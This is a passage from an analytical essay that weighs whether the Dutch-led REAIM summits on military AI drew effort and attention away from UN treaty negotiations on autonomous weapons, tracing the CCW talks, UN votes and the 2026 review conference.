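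RSIS was concerned by the fall in endorsements and noted that the third summit had ended without any indication of a fourth. It did not dismiss REAIM, because middle powers such as the Netherlands and South Korea had started it and could keep it going without the United States and China. REAIM would then be a coalition of willing states, the kind of group Hoekstra had thought too small to make an effective treaty. The Dutch government could reply that a voluntary text puts its endorsers at little disadvantage if China ignores it, whereas a treaty would restrict their armed forces and not their rivals'. But that is true only because the text binds nobody, which is what the critics objected to.

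## The charge that it drew effort away from a UN treaty

Campaigners feared that the summit, which produced a voluntary text, would make governments less likely to keep working on a treaty elsewhere. In February 2023 Stop Killer Robots wrote that the Call to Action and the American declaration "resist growing international momentum" towards a treaty. By its count, more than 80 states were then calling for negotiations on new rules.

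Stop Killer Robots returned to the subject in *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024), published just before the second REAIM summit that September. The campaign warned that states "should not get distracted" by initiatives that fail to engage seriously with the consequences of military AI in real wars. It doubted that REAIM would engage with them seriously, partly because the summit was also an industry event where companies that want armies to adopt more AI exhibited. It urged governments to adopt a UN General Assembly resolution that autumn mandating treaty negotiations.

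This charge combines three claims: that the summit replaced the UN talks, that it competed with them for the attention of ministers and diplomats, and that it gave governments an easy way to look responsible without accepting any rules. Stop Killer Robots did not make the first claim in either statement.

### The Belén Communiqué

Campaigners could soon contrast the summit with another conference. On 23 and 24 February 2023, a week after the summit in The Hague, the government of Costa Rica and a local organisation, FUNPADEM, hosted a regional meeting on autonomous weapons. Thirty-three Latin American and Caribbean states issued the Belén Communiqué there, according to Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty*. They called for the "urgent negotiation" of a legally binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations, and described meaningful human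 control as "paramount". The Netherlands was one of 13 observers, along with the United States and Russia, and did not adopt the text.

A month later, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, which helped found Stop Killer Robots, wrote in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* that the Communiqué was much stronger than the Dutch and American texts, neither of which addressed the need for new law. They also warned that the Dutch and American initiatives could encourage more investment in autonomous weapons.

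The Communiqué is also non-binding, but the governments that adopted it used it to call for a binding agreement, which the endorsers in The Hague did not do. The two groups of states had very different interests, though. Docherty and Wareham named ten countries that were investing heavily in military AI and autonomous weapons, and none is in Latin America or the Caribbean. China, the United Kingdom and the United States are on the list, and all three endorsed the Call to Action. The United States had opposed treaty negotiations for years, so it probably would not have endorsed a text that called for them.

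### Inside or outside the CCW

Hoekstra and Ollongren addressed autonomous weapons at the end of the Dutch government's letter of 23 June 2023, partly because parliament's defence committee had asked them to. They wrote that REAIM was broader than the mandate of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts and was therefore not an alternative platform for formal consultation or decisions on autonomous weapons. They added that REAIM's results were compatible with what the Netherlands was seeking in the CCW.

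This is a good answer to the claim that the summit replaced the UN talks. The expert group met on 6 March 2023, less than three weeks after the summit, and went on meeting until September 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired it for its last three years. REAIM didn't take the wider subject of military AI away from the UN either. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office, the General Assembly first considered that subject in 2024, and states had previously discussed it only in smaller groups outside the UN. The letter doesn't answer the other two claims, because a summit with no power to decide anything can still take up diplomats' time or improve a government's image.

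The critics' own support for work outside the CCW complicates the charge. Three months before the summit, Human Rights Watch (2022) advised treaty supporters to consider leaving the CCW for an independent process or one begun by the General Assembly. Docherty and Wareham repeated the advice after the summit, writing that like-minded states had negotiated strong treaties elsewhere in 15 months or less and that it was "time to step outside the CCW". Article 36 praised the Belén Communiqué for making political work outside the CCW normal. Hoekstra hosted a summit outside the UN but defended the CCW as the place to negotiate.

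So the critics could hardly object to the summit merely for taking place outside the UN. Some supporters of a treaty even welcomed it for that reason. The website Events in Focus (2026) lists it beside the Costa Rican conference among the talks that had, "luckily", not stayed within the CCW. The critics objected to what the summit led to. A government that invites 80 delegations and drafts a text with a smaller group beforehand has much of what it needs to start an independent treaty process, as Belhaj had urged Hoekstra to do, but the Dutch used these means for a dialogue that did not have a treaty as its stated goal.

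### The competition for attention

The summit attracted more attention than the expert group. In *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, Boulanin puts attendance in The Hague at 2,500, somewhat above the Dutch figure, and attendance at a usual meeting of the expert group at around 200. The summit also drew ministers. Boulanin writes that for a decade diplomats had discussed AI and international security almost exclusively through autonomous weapons, and that this changed in 2023, when autonomous weapons became one concern among several.

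REAIM contributed to that change, but so did other events. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Boulanin cites its publicity as one reason the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023. The British government held a summit on the safety of civilian AI in November 2023. Diplomats would probably have widened their agenda even without Hoekstra.

A wider agenda need not mean less interest in autonomous weapons. In March 2023 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2023) listed the summit among several signs of growing international attention to the concerns these weapons raise. The ICRC wants a treaty as much as the campaigners do, so it had no obvious reason to overstate the Dutch summit's value.

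That spring, states resumed their old disputes in the expert group. Most supported a "two-tiered" approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Brazilian chair drafted detailed requirements, but the United States, Russia and others objected to many of them. The group eventually agreed that states must not use weapons "incapable of being used in compliance" with international humanitarian law. Boulanin calls this formula rather tautological. It closely resembles the Dutch ministers' standard wording for the weapons they wanted to ban. In November 2023 the CCW's members told the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding.

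By then Austria and other states, disappointed with the expert group's results from the spring, had taken the subject to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Its 2023 resolution asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. Boulanin says that the United States, the United Kingdom and France supported it only on condition that it named the expert group as the main forum. *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (Stop Killer Robots, 2024) reports that a second resolution in 2024 mandated talks in New York that would be open to all states for the first time. The campaign had wanted a mandate to negotiate, but the talks, held in May 2025, were only consultations. Human Rights Watch (2025) still considered the Assembly more inclusive than the CCW and able to examine the subject more thoroughly.

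The Netherlands and South Korea proposed a resolution on military AI in the UN General Assembly in 2024. According to the United Nations, only North Korea and Russia voted against the draft in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes before the full Assembly does. The committee had approved the second resolution on autonomous weapons one day earlier.

| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | Source |
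|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 1 November 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 5 | 8 | Boulanin |
| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 161 | 3 | 13 | Stop Killer Robots |
| First Committee, 6 November 2024 | Military AI | 165 | 2 | 6 | United Nations |
| Full Assembly, 2 December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 | Human Rights Watch |
| Full Assembly, 24 December 2024 | Military AI | 159 | 2 | 5 | UN General Assembly |

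The votes give no sign that work on one subject reduced support for the other. Austria, which led the work on autonomous weapons, and Brazil were both among the 22 states that first sponsored the draft on military AI, according to the UN General Assembly's copy. Neither had endorsed the Call to Action. But negotiations, unlike votes, take months of work by experts, and small foreign ministries have few of them. In 2026 alone, such a ministry could have sent its expert to a REAIM summit in February, a UN meeting on military AI in June, the expert group in late summer and the CCW's review conference in November. The critics did not quantify the time REAIM took from treaty work, so this part of their charge remains plausible but unproven.

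### The resolution on military AI

The Government of the Netherlands' *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024) describes resolution 79/239, on military AI, as "the result of" the summit's Call to Action. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), never mentions REAIM. The link is still believable, because the two governments that organised the first summit also submitted the resolution, and some of its wording resembles that of the Call to Action, such as "lessons learned" and "multi-stakeholder approach". The Global Commission (GC REAIM) that Hoekstra had announced in The Hague later sent its views to the secretary-general under the resolution. In its *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the commission warned that swarms of autonomous weapons aimed at people could become a new category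 of weapons of mass destruction.

The Assembly also kept the two subjects apart in the resolution, as the ministers had in their letter. It welcomed progress in the expert group and asked the secretary-general for a report on military AI focused on "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". A further resolution in 2025 led to informal talks in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, where Stop Killer Robots called for strong rules against what it termed the automation of violence.

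RSIS mentions the opposite suspicion, that the new UN talks drew states away from REAIM and so caused the drop in endorsements at its third summit. It calls this misleading because the same two governments were behind both, and it sees the resolutions as a way to bring REAIM's ideas to more states.

Keeping the subjects apart protects the expert group from a rival, but it splits discussion of the same technology between two forums. Software that recognises armed men in video images belongs in the talks on military AI if it recommends targets to an officer, but in the expert group if an army installs it in a drone that attacks on its own. It makes the same mistakes in both uses. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found that states may be missing an opportunity to align the two discussions. They interviewed officials from all the UN's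 regional groups, with funding from the Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries. They also concluded that the CCW was still the pre-eminent forum for autonomous weapons two and a half years after the summit, which critics said had drawn effort away from it.

### The review conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty had grown by the time the expert group's mandate ran out. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, 66 of them members of the CCW. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, In den Bosch later told the committee preparing the review conference that the group had adopted its final report by consensus at its last session, held from 31 August to 4 September. *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that by the end of that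 session the count had reached 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members, a majority.

Majority support was not enough to start negotiations at the review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia held the conference up on the first day by objecting to the agenda. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that states start negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States suggested spending five years on optional guidelines instead, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

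*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter from an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the text was weakened. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night this had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, the drafters replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted the prohibitions and restrictions. States have until 2028 to agree, by consensus, on an instrument that may or may not be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", although she conceded that the glass might be half empty.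 Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

It's hard to blame REAIM for this outcome. Russia had been blocking negotiations since 2021, and the Dutch never invited it to the summit in The Hague. The United States had also opposed a treaty before REAIM began. ABC News, NPR and Løvold do not name REAIM among the obstacles. It is unclear from these events whether other governments would have started a treaty process outside the CCW if REAIM had not existed. The Netherlands probably would not have, given Hoekstra's view that a ban needed almost every country. If Dutch policy held back a treaty, its loyalty to the CCW likely did more damage than the summit. Løvold concluded that states serious about rules would now have to pursue them elsewhere.

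### A cheap way to look responsible

Docherty and Wareham made this charge most directly, writing that voluntary measures may appeal to countries that oppose new law but want to be seen as "doing something". Gizmodo summed up the rights groups' verdict on the summit as "feeble" window dressing.

Endorsing the Call to Action required little of states. Boulanin, who attended the summit, reports that the organisers circulated the final text very late and then listed states as endorsers unless they opted out, so a government could have joined the list without making a decision. Several observers also said the text contained little new, since in their view it went no further than the eleven principles that CCW members had adopted in 2019.

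The expert group's talks in 2023 offer some evidence that governments treat voluntary and binding commitments differently. The chair wanted autonomous weapons to be reliable, explainable and traceable. According to Boulanin, the states that resisted this most included the United States and the United Kingdom, which had already adopted similar principles for their own armed forces. They argued that the principles had no basis in international humanitarian law. But they had adopted their own in 2020 and 2022, before REAIM, so they did not need the summit to look responsible at home while resisting rules in Geneva. By 2026 the United States would not endorse even REAIM's voluntary text.

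The critics named no government that had cited the Call to Action as a reason to refuse a treaty. The nearest example is the Dutch government, which told parliament that the summit had carried out the Koopmans motion, although the motion asked for binding international rules. Even there the effect was limited, as Hammelburg asked the ministers about a ban again four days after the summit closed.
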